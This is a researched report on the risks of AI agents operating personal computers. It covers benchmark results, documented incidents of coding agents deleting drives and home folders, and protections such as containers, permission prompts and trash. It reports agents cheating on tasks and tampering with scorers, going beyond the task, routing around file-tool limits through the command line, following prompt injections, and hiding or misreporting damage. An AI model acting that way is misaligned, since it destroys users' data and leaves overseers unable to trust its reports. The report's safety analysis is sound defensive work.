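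In the OS-Blind tests, Opus did harm on 144 tasks. It did so in every run on 89 of them and in only some runs on the other 55. On those 55, a user who saw one safe run would have had little basis for predicting whether the next would be safe.

Sonnet's refusals varied too. The researchers reran 43 tasks that it had consistently refused at the first step, and this time it did harm on 12. When they replaced each request with a list of small steps that a planning model had produced for the same job, it did harm on 34. They then had Sonnet infer the original request from those steps, and when they used its version instead, it did harm on 37. The wording of a request can therefore matter a good deal, even when the purpose hardly changes.

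The clearest evidence about current models comes from simple questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 text and image prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in families of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and the related versions. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4%.

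The researchers kept only starting questions that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries, so the rates overstate how often models fail at easy questions in general. The gap between the two measures is more informative, because all 18 models had one, and it was very wide among the weakest.

Kelly and colleagues tested models on single answers without tools. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. An agent that works from screenshots depends on visual perception. One that reads the accessibility tree or calls system functions depends on it less, which is a reason for desktop developers to provide those routes. Unlike the models in this test, an agent on a desktop can take another screenshot and correct itself, but it can also misread a dialog and click before it looks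 again.

### Cheating on tasks

An agent may also finish a task in a way that defeats its purpose. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching a goal by undermining it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect.

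The 20 models cheated in between 0.8% of runs (GPT-6.2 Astra) and 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash). Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal adds that the margins of error are wide. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, the range is 1.2% to 7.8%. Small differences among the best models therefore mean little, but the gap between the best and worst models is much too large to be chance.

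In one scenario, much like tidying a folder, an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. For someone overseeing the agent, the missing report might be worse than the deletion, because nobody would know to look for a backup.

The four open-weight models in the test cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. Canonical plans to run similar models on users' own machines, which protects privacy but could make the agent less trustworthy. That depends on the model used, and those Gray Swan tested may differ from the ones that would fit on a laptop.

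Cheating rates also depend heavily on the setting. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate cheat. Of those who saw a cheat that had been accepted, 94% copied it, and 34% still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. An agent that rarely cheats when tested alone may therefore cheat more on a desktop where several agents read one another's work.

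Gray Swan's cheating test and the exam by Kelly and colleagues measure whether a person can rely on an agent to read a situation correctly and do the job as intended. The leading models are good at both but still fail at times. Neither test directly measures desktop accidents. A wrong count of coffee mugs harms nobody, and an agent can cheat without damaging anything or delete the lease while honestly trying to tidy up.

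### From a virtual machine to a home computer

It would be a mistake to read the 48% for Opus as the chance that an agent harms its user on an ordinary day. Every OS-Blind task contains a hazard, because the researchers put one there. The rate of harm in daily use also depends on how often hazards occur:

rate of harm = share of tasks with a hazard × chance of harm when there is one

The tests estimate how often an agent does harm when it encounters a hazard, but nobody has measured how often home users' requests involve one. If an agent does harm in 40% of these encounters, roughly Opus's rate for a single attempt, and one request in 100 involves a hazard, it does harm about four times in every 1,000 requests. If only one request in 10,000 involves a hazard, the figure is four in 100,000. Some hazards are also more common than others. A convincing fake bank site may be rare, but almost every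 folder contains something its owner wants to keep, so the OSGuard result is probably closer to daily life than most of OS-Blind.

The formula leaves out mistakes that happen without any special hazard, such as clicking the wrong button. A benchmark of a few hundred ordinary tasks is too small to detect the rare errors that add up over a year of use.

No real user was present in these tests either. A user might stop the agent on seeing it select the whole browsing history, or answer its question about which files matter, which would make daily use safer than the tests. But people also give vaguer instructions than researchers do, walk away while the agent works, and approve requests without reading them. Tests without users cannot show which of these effects is larger.

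OS-Blind and OSGuard both tested Claude 4.5 models from 2025, so their rates may not apply to current agents. There is some evidence of improvement. OpenAI built a test of whether a model that faces a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its released products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is the company's own test and covers only one kind of overreach, so it provides little evidence of how agents treat files that nobody has marked as off-limits. Running OSGuard on the late-2026 models would be more useful to desktop developers than another test of whether agents refuse openly harmful requests.

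Better benchmark scores do not guarantee good work outside the laboratory. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None of the six, including the two that lead Epoch AI's own index of AI capabilities, met the standard the group expects of an employee. Accounts from people who use agents are closer to daily life, but they cannot establish how often agents fail. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaviour, 622 of them involving destructive actions, but does not count the tasks that went well.

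## Reported cases of lost files and unwanted commands

Users' most detailed accounts of accidents involve coding agents, which write software and can run commands on the user's computer. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of such agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. They classed 158 as incidents with confirmed harm and the rest as demonstrated attacks or as weaknesses not yet shown to cause harm. Agents overwrote files slightly more often than they deleted them. In 42% of the incidents and attacks, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on.

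A later accident, from June 2026, left enough evidence to follow it from the request to the loss.

### From an empty folder to a whole drive

On 15 June, a user asked the agent built into Cursor, a code editor, to move a project folder from the Windows desktop to the D: drive. The user had turned on auto-run, which lets the agent run commands without asking first. The user's post on Cursor's forum, *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, includes the command and quotes the saved records of the session.

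The agent moved the folder, which left an empty folder on the desktop. It then began removing the empty folder, although the user had not asked for that. It labelled the step "Force remove empty Desktop folder via cmd", so the aim was harmless.

The agent used `rmdir`, a Windows command that removes folders. The option `/s` makes it remove everything inside the folder as well, and `/q` stops it from asking for confirmation. The agent passed the command to `cmd`, an old Windows program that interprets typed commands, in roughly this form:

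`cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"c:\Users\name\Desktop\folder\""`

The command has one pair of quotation marks inside another. In many programming languages, a backslash before an inner quotation mark makes the computer treat the mark as ordinary text, but `cmd` does not follow that convention. According to the user's reconstruction, `cmd` lost the path to the folder and ran `rmdir` on the whole C: drive. The stray backslash is the likely cause, because Windows treats a single backslash as the path to the top of the current drive.

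The `rmdir` command was meant to remove one empty folder, but it worked through the drive and produced about 95 KB of output, full of "access denied" messages about files elsewhere that it had no permission to delete. According to the model's recorded reasoning afterward, a quoting problem had deleted the root of C: by mistake, and the move had succeeded.

The command ran at 21:56, and the user noticed the damage at about 23:00. Roughly 200 GB was gone, including most of the installed programs. The user needed the computer for work the next day, so they saved Cursor's session records and reinstalled Windows around midnight.

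One step before running `rmdir`, the agent had called Cursor's built-in function for deleting a file, and according to the records, the user approved that call. The `rmdir` command could delete far more, but it ran without approval and was missing from Cursor's log of files deleted by AI, which tracks only the built-in function.

Cursor's staff replied that they already knew about the quoting problem, but gave no date for a fix. They advised the user to make the agent ask before every command and to add a written rule against deleting folders with their contents. They acknowledged that Cursor's deletion protection mainly catches `rm`, the delete command on Linux and macOS.

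The fault was still present in a version built nine days after the accident. In *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, another user describes an agent that tried to remove one add-on for the image generator ComfyUI but began deleting from the root of the D: drive. The user lost the ComfyUI installation, some games and other files. Staff called the scenario familiar and said the protections did not yet cover every form of quoting.

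A better model might write the command correctly more often, but Cursor could fix this fault without one by checking which folder a command will actually delete before running it.

### Two drives lost with Antigravity

Google's coding program Antigravity has had similar accidents. In late 2025, according to Windows Central, a developer who needed to restart a server for an unfinished application asked the agent to clear its cache first. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* identifies the developer as Tassos M and gives the command the agent ran as `rmdir /s /q d:\`. This time the command itself named the wrong location, so it deleted the whole D: drive. Attempts to recover the files largely failed.

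Tassos was running Antigravity in Turbo mode, which executes commands without user input. Slashdot reports that Tassos accepted some of the blame but argued that responsibility is shared when a tool can issue a catastrophic, irreversible command. Google said it was investigating, according to Audience Intelligence's *Clear the cache*.

On 21 July 2026, another Antigravity user was downloading academic journals in bulk when a minor error occurred. The user told the agent to stop, delete the working folders it had created in that session, and start again. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the user quotes the agent as saying it had run `rmdir /s /q \`. The lone backslash refers to the root of the drive, so the command deleted the user's files from C: and much of Windows.

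The user first reported a total and irreversible loss that included decades of personal files, but later wrote that most of the files were in cloud storage and had been recovered. The user also claimed at first that Antigravity ran commands automatically by default. After other participants disputed this, the user wrote that the tool often asked for permission and that people get used to granting it. It is therefore unclear whether anyone approved the command that caused the loss. Nobody from Google replied in the thread.

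The user also suspected that the agent had ignored the earlier conversation, which limited the work to the journal folders. The backslash is a simpler explanation, since it could make a command apply to the whole drive even if the agent had chosen the correct folder.

The CyberSec Guru describes a quoting error in an agent's clean-up command on a Linux server. The command was supposed to insert the name of each cache folder into a deletion, but the agent used the wrong kind of quotation marks, so the system filled in the name too early, when it was still blank. The resulting command was to delete everything on the system instead of only the contents of a given folder.

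### The wrong home folder

A home folder holds a person's documents, settings and, often, saved passwords. On Linux and macOS, commands can refer to it as `~` or `$HOME`, so an error of a few characters can put the whole folder at risk.

In December 2025, a Reddit user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to clean up packages in an old project. Willison (2025), a programmer's blog, quotes the command that followed: `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three items look like project folders, but `~/` is the user's home folder. According to *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, a copy of the Reddit post, the command covered the desktop, documents, downloads and stored passwords. Claude itself made the diagnosis after examining the log, but anyone who knows what `~/` means can confirm it from the command.

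More reports followed in July 2026, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.6. The technology investor Matt Shumer said the model had deleted almost every file on a Mac, according to it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure*. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on Codex at OpenAI, investigated "a handful of reports" and confirmed the problem in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. The deletions happened most often when users had given Codex full access, with no sandbox and no automatic review of risky actions. The model tried to point `$HOME` to a temporary folder and then deleted the real home folder by mistake.

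An agent can sensibly redefine `$HOME` to run a test without cluttering the user's own folder, because many programs store their settings wherever `$HOME` points. But if the new definition does not apply where the clean-up command runs, `$HOME` still points to the user's own folder.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI called such deletions extremely rare but said they should not happen even in the unprotected mode. OpenAI's published safety description of the model had documented a broader form of this behaviour, in which the model looks for another way to finish a task and takes a destructive action instead of asking. Telling the model to be especially persistent made this worse. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reports that OpenAI was changing the instructions it gives the model, steering users towards safer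 permission settings and adding safeguards.

Vaughan (2026) states in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, a blog post about Codex, that none of the reported deletions happened with the sandbox or approvals on. This is good evidence that full access is dangerous, but weaker evidence that the sandbox is safe, because an agent can still delete files inside the folder it may write to. The problem predates GPT-5.6. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026), a user who had enabled full access reports that in March an agent running GPT-5.4 emptied the project folder and deleted files from the desktop and elsewhere.

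### A deletion script tested on real files

In August 2026, the developer Sebastien Guillemot lost a home folder to an agent that was trying to make deletion safer, according to the developer's thread on X, *Bad news* (Guillemot, 2026). Agents had been filling the disk with files in `/tmp`, the Linux folder for temporary data, so Guillemot asked Claude Fable 5 to give each agent its own temporary area that the system would clear afterwards.

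Guillemot said the first script was too complicated. The agent then began an unrequested critical review of its design. The review triggered Anthropic's safety classifier twice, and each time the system switched to a less capable model, ending with Claude Opus 4.8. That model correctly noticed that a link inside `/tmp` can point to files elsewhere, so deleting through the link might destroy them. It wrote a script that was supposed to delete only what was in `/tmp`, and tested it by trying to delete the home folder. The script deleted the home folder but could not delete `/tmp`, where the unwanted files remained.

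Press accounts give a different cause. 机器之心's *Claude安全机制大翻车，AI怒删开发者700GB主目录* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the test passed and correctly marked the home folder as off-limits. A later step, meant to remove the test's temporary files, reused a variable that still contained the path to the home folder. In both versions, the agent tested a deletion tool using the path to irreplaceable files, when a new, empty folder would have worked just as well.

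Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* puts the loss at 700 GB and a week's work, and suggests that the switch of models may have contributed. That is possible, but nothing in Guillemot's thread shows that Fable would have run a safer test. Guillemot first posted "It's all gone", but many of the files turned out to be on the code-hosting site GitHub, and Codex pieced together others from fragments left on the disk.

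### Mistaken beliefs about an earlier step

Some agents write valid commands based on incorrect information about the computer. In July 2025, product manager Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move some files, according to Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* reports that the agent tried to create a new folder, failed, and continued as if the folder existed. Its move commands then overwrote all but one of the files, and Gupta could not restore them.

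The agent told Gupta that it had sent the files to an unknown location. A reader objected in the discussion thread *Another AI fail* that moving files to a missing folder produces an error and does not delete them. That is true of some move commands, but others treat the missing folder's name as a new name for the file. If there is no folder called "new", moving `a.txt` to "new" renames the file "new". Moving `b.txt` to "new" can then replace that file, and further moves can do the same until only the last file is left. This matches the reported result better than the agent's explanation does. Listing the folder's contents after the first move would have revealed the mistake while it was still easy to correct.

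In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 deleted a Windows user's profile folder after being asked for a backup, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*. The folder's path is something like `C:\Users\name` in Windows, but `/c/Users/name` in the Unix-style command line that the agent was using. The agent mistook the second path for a backup in the wrong place, deleted the original folder as a result, and replied, "Sorry, typo."

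The agent typed the path it intended but misunderstood what that path referred to, so the typo explanation is also wrong. It could have checked safely by creating an empty file under one name and looking for it under the other, which would have shown that both names led to the same folder.

### How the causes compare

These accidents show how particular errors happen, and Zhong and colleagues counted how often each kind appears in public reports. A report can appear in several rows, for example when an agent writes a bad command while its user has approvals switched off.

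| Cause | Reports out of 290 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuing the wrong goal | 76 | Deleting files that the user wanted to archive |
| Going beyond the task | 50 | Deleting all of a project's code when told to delete only files the agent had made |
| Using a tool incorrectly | 27 | Deleting the home folder while trying to remove a file named "~" |
| Ignoring an instruction | 38 | Skipping the user's rules while concentrating on the problem |
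| Losing an instruction from a long session | 28 | Continuing after the software had dropped the rule from the model's input |
| Following a prompt injection | 21 | Leaking passwords or keys after reading a web page |
| Using the command line to avoid limits on file tools | 77 | Running `rm` after the built-in delete function was unavailable |
| A filter that checks a command's wording | 52 | Deleting through a Python script when the filter looks for `rm` |
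| Approvals switched off | 80 | Letting every action run without a question |
| An approval prompt that hides the effect | 31 | Approving a script whose contents the prompt does not show |

Quoting and syntax errors cause some of the worst losses, but only 27 reports involve incorrect tool use. Agents much more often pursue the wrong goal or do more than the user asked. These failures are harder for a desktop agent's software to catch, because it can check whether a command points to the top of a drive, but only the user may know which files are safe to delete.

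Instructions can fail in two ways that need different remedies. Sometimes the instruction is still in the model's input, but the model doesn't follow it. One agent wrote that it had focused on the problem and skipped checking the rules. In other cases the instruction has dropped out of the input. A long session can exceed the amount of text a model can take in, so the software replaces older parts with a summary, which may leave out an instruction such as "never touch my photos". A model that obeys instructions more reliably would help with the first problem but, as Zhong and colleagues point out, can't by itself solve the second, because it no longer receives the instruction.

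Switching approvals off removes a chance to notice that an agent has chosen the wrong folder, though it doesn't cause the mistake. How much approvals help depends on the command. Tassos could have seen `d:\` in the Antigravity command, but the Cursor command displayed the correct folder, and only someone who knew how `cmd` handles quotation marks would have suspected a problem. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

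Agents also often fail to report the damage they cause. Where Zhong and colleagues could tell how an agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and made false statements about the result in 11%. Of the cases where they could tell whether recovery was possible, 40% involved some permanent loss and another 29% took considerable work to repair.

Agents have also destroyed remote databases. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, destroyed one of the developer Bruno Lemos's databases. A local trash folder or file backup would not have protected the data in these cases, because it was on somebody else's server.

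### Why these reports cannot give a rate

Nobody knows how many people lost files to coding agents and never posted about it, or how many sessions ended without trouble. The 158 incidents confirmed in two years, among millions of users, therefore cannot show whether an agent is safer than a person doing the same job, or whether late-2026 models have fewer accidents than those of 2025. OpenAI's phrase "extremely rare" may be accurate, but the company gave no session count to support it.

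Sudden, obvious losses are also more likely to be reported. In the cases where Zhong and colleagues knew whether the user had noticed the harm, 83% of users had noticed it immediately. A user whose agent deletes an old lease may not notice the loss for years, and by then may not connect it with the agent.

Dramatic stories spread more widely than ordinary ones. *I broke something* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in September that Claude Code had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. That is well over 400 files a second, too fast for anyone to limit the damage much by pressing "stop", and the size of the number is part of why the story spread. Companies also have their own reasons to repeat such stories. Docker, which makes software for isolating programs, uses the December 2025 Claude Code accident to introduce advice based on its own products.

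The evidence for these cases varies widely. Cursor's staff recognised the fault in the June case, and the user could supply the records. OpenAI investigated the Codex deletions itself. The only source for the backup accident is one Reddit user, who wrote that the agent had wiped an "entire drive", although the command covered only the user's profile folder. In *Gemini CLI Bug Report*, someone accuses Google's agent of deleting a folder associated with its competitor Claude and mentions screenshots as proof, but another participant had to ask for them. Even with screenshots, one deleted folder would be weak evidence that the agent deleted it because of its association with Claude.

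An agent's apology can't reliably replace a log, because the model writes it afterwards from whatever remains in its input. Gemini CLI's explanation and Opus 5's "typo" explanation were both wrong. These disputes would be much easier to settle if the desktop kept its own record of what an agent did, somewhere the agent could not alter it.

### Agents that users installed themselves

In these cases, users had installed the agents themselves (Cursor, Antigravity, Codex, Claude Code or Gemini CLI), usually to write software. None of the agents came with the operating system, so the accidents are not evidence that Microsoft's agent connectors or Canonical's planned features lose files. They do support Microsoft's claim that people already run powerful agents and that the system needs to limit them.

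A built-in agent with the same command line and the same account could make all of these mistakes. A narrower design would prevent some of them. If the desktop offered a function for removing a folder, the agent could pass the folder's location as separate data, with no nested quotation marks for `cmd` to parse incorrectly. The function could also refuse to remove a drive or a home folder. But like Microsoft's connectors, it would help only if the agent could not run `rmdir` instead.

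Building agents into the desktop would also expose people with less technical skill to these accidents. Guillemot could recover code from GitHub and knew how to search a damaged disk for fragments, which many people do not. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, Claude also deleted a year of the professor's lecture notes. Most people would ask a desktop agent to do tasks much more like renumbering pages than developing software.

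## Confinement, permission prompts and undo

The Cursor agent that emptied a C: drive would have done far less damage if Windows had kept it out of folders its task didn't involve. An operating system can enforce this limit from outside the agent, so it holds even when the model makes a mistake or follows a stranger's instructions. Microsoft has built two such systems for Windows, and Linux users already have several. These systems mainly address the fear of destructive actions and part of the privacy objection, but not the objections about energy use or training data. A confined agent is also just as unpredictable, although its mistakes can't spread as far.

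### A separate Windows account for each agent

Agent Workspace gives each agent its own Windows account and session, according to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025). The agent can use applications on its own desktop while the user keeps working, with only a limited view of what the user is doing. Windows keeps one standard account out of another's personal files, so the agent starts without access to most of the user's files. The separate account also lets Windows distinguish the agent's actions from the user's, which helps people who worry about losing track of what their computer does.

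The feature is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and this enables it for everyone who uses the computer, so one parent could decide for a whole family. Turning it off removes the agents' access to personal folders. This partly provides the kill switch Ubuntu users asked for, but it doesn't affect an agent installed as an ordinary program.

An agent in the workspace can request read and write access to six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Windows asks for consent by default, and a settings page for each agent offers the choices "Allow always", "Ask every time" and "Never allow". Each choice covers all six folders, so someone who wants an agent to tidy Downloads must also give it access to Documents. In the same document, Microsoft says permissions should be "granular, specific and time bound", but the preview it described in December 2025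 fell well short of that. The design does keep the agent out of most of the rest of the user's profile, where programs store their settings and often passwords.

Microsoft warns people to understand the risks before they turn the feature on. Models can hallucinate and behave unexpectedly, and a prompt injection can lead an agent to send out data or install malware. A separate account reduces what a misled agent can reach, but it doesn't prevent either problem. The folder settings also don't limit where the agent can send a file it is allowed to read.

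### Microsoft Execution Containers

Microsoft's second system, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), does limit network access. Microsoft previewed it in June 2026 and made it generally available in October. A developer or administrator lists the files and network destinations a task needs, and Windows blocks access to everything else.

The October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of a coding agent updating a website. The agent is allowed to change the site's files and to read the live server's configuration to see how the site runs. It might then try to change that configuration because that seems the quickest solution, and this could take the site down. Windows blocks the change whether it comes from the model, a plugin or a script. The policy sits outside the container, so the agent can't grant itself more access.

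A container confines an agent better than a check inside one tool. When Gemini CLI's file tool blocked a write outside the assigned folder, the agent wrote the file through the command line. A container restricts both the file tool and the command line if both run inside it, but developers choose what to put there. GitHub's Copilot command-line agent runs shell commands in a sandbox and its built-in file tools outside it, so the sandbox policy applies to those tools only to the extent that the agent's own code enforces it.

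Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes several strengths of container. Process isolation runs a program within the user's own session but under tighter restrictions. It starts quickly, so it suits a coding agent that runs many short commands. Session isolation adds a separate account and keeps the agent away from the user's desktop, clipboard, keyboard and mouse, so it can't draw a fake password window on the user's screen or type into the user's applications. The first version supported only sessions without a visible desktop, which ruled out agents that work by clicking.

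Both kinds share the Windows kernel with everything else on the machine, so a flaw in the kernel could let an agent escape. A micro-VM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, is harder to escape. Microsoft added micro-VMs to its roadmap in June, noting research on language models that are learning to break out of sandboxes. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) still described virtual machines as a future option in October.

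The containers protect only people whose agents use them. Millward reports that Codex, GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw do, and that support in Claude Code was still to come. Home users also have no administrator to write a policy for them. One answer is a policy that limits the agent to a folder the user chooses. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* lists a demonstration in which the coding service Replit builds a file-cleanup program that works on a folder the user selects.

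It is less certain how well the limits hold. In the notes to the June code, Microsoft wrote that some policies were "overly permissive" and that nobody should yet treat them as security boundaries. It promised to fix the known cases before wider release. Holmwood (2026) read that code closely for *MXC Internals*, but did not test it, and found that a limit's strength depends on the system and the mode. The kernel enforces some limits, while others work only if the confined program cooperates. On Linux, for example, a policy that allows only certain websites sends traffic through a filter that a program can avoid by opening its own connection. On macOS, the same kind of policy let the program contact any site. Blocking the network completely was more dependable on Linux, because the container then had no connection to use.

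Holmwood also found that, under session isolation, sharing a folder with an agent shared everything beneath it, so sharing the top of a drive would have exposed the whole drive. As a temporary fix, the developers had added a filter that dropped such requests, but their comments acknowledged that some ways of writing a path would get past it. These findings concern a preview, and Microsoft may have fixed the problems by October.

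### Snap, Flatpak and bubblewrap

Linux had ways to confine applications before AI agents existed. A strictly confined snap can normally use only its own files until the system connects it to an "interface", a named permission such as access to the camera. The interface for personal files covers everything in the home folder except hidden files, where many programs keep settings and keys. Ubuntu's desktop usually connects this interface automatically, so an agent packaged as a snap could request it and then delete the user's documents.

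Canonical introduced a finer control in Ubuntu 24.10 as an experimental option. When a confined application tries to open a personal file, the system holds the request and asks the user, who can allow access to that file or a whole folder, either once or permanently. A user could therefore give an agent access to Downloads but not Documents. But many programming tools need to run other software from anywhere on the machine, so they use a looser form of snap called "classic", which has none of these limits. The developer of an agent that uses the command line would have the same reason to ask for it.

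Flatpak handles files through portals, as it does screen control. When a sandboxed application needs a file, the portal opens a file chooser outside the sandbox, and the application receives only what the user picks. This resembles the capabilities that Miller and colleagues favoured, because choosing the Downloads folder also grants permission to use it, without a separate prompt. But a Flatpak can also declare standing access to the entire home folder, in which case it doesn't need the portal to open files there.

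People can also build a sandbox themselves with bubblewrap, a small Linux tool that gives a program an altered view of the disk. Holmwood lists the steps, and MXC uses bubblewrap by default on Linux. The tool first presents the whole system as read-only, then makes the chosen folders writable, and can cover any private folder with an empty one. Everything not covered stays readable, so an agent that can write only to Downloads could still read tax records elsewhere. Users who care about privacy also have to cover those folders or cut off the network.

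Confinement suits tasks that affect only one part of the system. It is much harder to apply to a request like "fix my Wi-Fi", because the agent has to change a service that the whole computer depends on. An agent packaged as a snap can get permission to control NetworkManager, but the same permission would let it shut down every connection. A repair agent needs narrower functions, such as "join a known network".

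### Tidying Downloads inside a container

Suppose an agent's commands run in an execution container that can write to Downloads but can't open other personal folders or access the network. The program that talks to the agent's remote model runs outside the container. The user types "tidy my Downloads folder". The results below assume the policy works as designed.

| What the agent tries to do | Result |
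|---|---|
| Sort installers, pictures and PDFs into subfolders | Allowed |
| Delete a duplicate | Allowed |
| Delete the only copy of a lease | Allowed |
| Replace one file with another of the same name | Allowed |
| Open or change a thesis in Documents | Blocked |
| Run a faulty command that targets the whole drive | Blocked elsewhere, but it could empty Downloads |
| Upload a payslip to a stranger's server | Blocked |
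| Start a downloaded installer | Possible, but the installer has the same limits |
| Give itself access to more folders | Blocked |
| Read a payslip and pass its text to the model's provider | Allowed |

The container blocks most actions that the account allows but the user didn't intend. It would prevent a stranger's invoice from getting the agent to fetch tax records, or a stray backslash from destroying Windows. The payslip in the last row still leaves the machine unless the model is local, because the program outside the container sends the model whatever the commands return.

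The lease is no safer than before, because in one of the fallback modes that Holmwood describes, permission to write to a folder explicitly includes permission to delete from it. The two are combined because moving a file takes it out of its old location, so Linux and Windows generally require the same right to move a file as to delete it. A developer can't solve the problem by leaving deletion out of the folder permission, because the agent could then no longer sort files.

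A desktop could avoid this by giving the agent read-only access to the folder. The agent would send its requests to a small service that can move a file or put it in the trash but cannot permanently delete it. The service could also refuse to overwrite anything. A built-in file connector could work this way, provided the agent had no other way to write to the folder. The agent might still misfile the lease under "Old scans", but the owner could find it there.

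### Sixteen attacks on four agents

The protections in agents that people already use are much less consistent. In May 2026, Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks on OpenClaw and three similar agents. IronClaw was built with security as a priority, Nanobot is deliberately small, and NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a container. The attacks arrived through either a malicious skill or a message to the agent. The researchers restored each virtual machine to a clean state before every run and counted an attack as successful if it worked within three tries.

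| Protection under attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over commands and downloaded code (2 attacks) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Separation between users and between skills (5) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Sandboxing (5) | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Limits on messages and web access (2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Protection of logs (2) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| All attacks (16) | 16 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

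Some of the zeros are weaker evidence than they seem, because four attacks did not apply to IronClaw and one did not apply to Nanobot. Sandboxing still did well against the five attacks that targeted it, which included attempts to steal passwords and to rewrite the agent's own code. All five worked on OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, and none worked on Nanobot. One attack got through on each of the other two agents because of small mistakes. Nanobot's sandbox runs only on Linux, however, and is off by default, so the researchers had to turn it on.

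Two attacks worked on all four agents. One extracted another user's data, which matters less on a home computer with a single user. The other got the agent to message people it had no authority to contact, which is a problem on any computer, and none of the four had any protection against it. The researchers used an open-weight Qwen model. When they repeated the attacks on IronClaw with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, most still worked. These agents are not part of any desktop, and the newest models may resist more of the attacks. But a desktop that restricts only file access would not prevent unauthorized messages.

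### Approval fatigue

Software can also prompt the user for permission before an agent acts, but this works only if the user reads the prompt. Permission prompts are the most direct answer to people who fear losing control, and they can catch mistakes inside a permitted folder, which confinement can't.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, so only about one prompt in 14 stopped anything. This doesn't prove that users were careless, since most of the requests were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, from February 2026, found that new Claude Code users approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%.

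The same study found that experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to watch the work and step in when something looks wrong, instead of checking each step. This is a sensible way to supervise slow work with visible results, such as editing a program, but it is little use against a command that deletes hundreds of files a second. Most of these users were probably comfortable with code, and someone who has never used a terminal might approve actions even more readily or refuse everything.

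Frequent prompts would tire even a careful user, and they would reduce the risk too little to justify the time they take. An agent that takes 50 actions a day and asks about each one produces 18,250 prompts a year. At five seconds each, answering them takes about 25 hours. If one action in 10,000 is destructive, about two of those prompts will be for destructive actions. A user who catches half of the destructive actions lowers the chance of losing something within the year from 84% to 60%.

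The prompt also has to show what the command will actually do. A prompt for the Cursor command would have displayed the right folder, and most people would have been fooled into approving it. Pirch and colleagues expect people to give agents more access than the agents need, as they tend to do with phone apps, and point out that a malicious skill can exploit this. They want permission requests to be specific, understandable and tied to behaviour the user can observe.

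Confining an agent can reduce how often it asks for permission. In October 2025 Anthropic reported that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use of Claude Code, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions within the sandbox's limits. Microsoft's engineers came to a similar view while building an agent that looks after cloud servers. Jaloza (2026), in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, describes human review as safer but slow and permanent credentials as convenient but risky. As a compromise, the team moved control out of the model and into the software that runs it.

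An agent inside a container will sometimes need more access than its policy allows. Millward reports that agents using Microsoft's containers can explain why a task has failed and ask the user or an administrator for access. A company can send the request to someone whose job is to judge it, but at home the person deciding is the one who wants the task finished. If the agent also writes the explanation, a prompt injection could make it write a convincing one, so the desktop should generate a separate description of which folder the agent is requesting and what it could do there.

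### Trash, snapshots and previews

Undo helps even when nobody notices a mistake in time to stop it. The simplest form is the trash folder, but `rm` and `rmdir`, the commands involved in most of the accidents, bypass it. On Linux, Flatpak already has a portal that lets sandboxed applications send files to the trash. Emptying the trash would need a separate permission, because an agent told to free up space might otherwise do that next.

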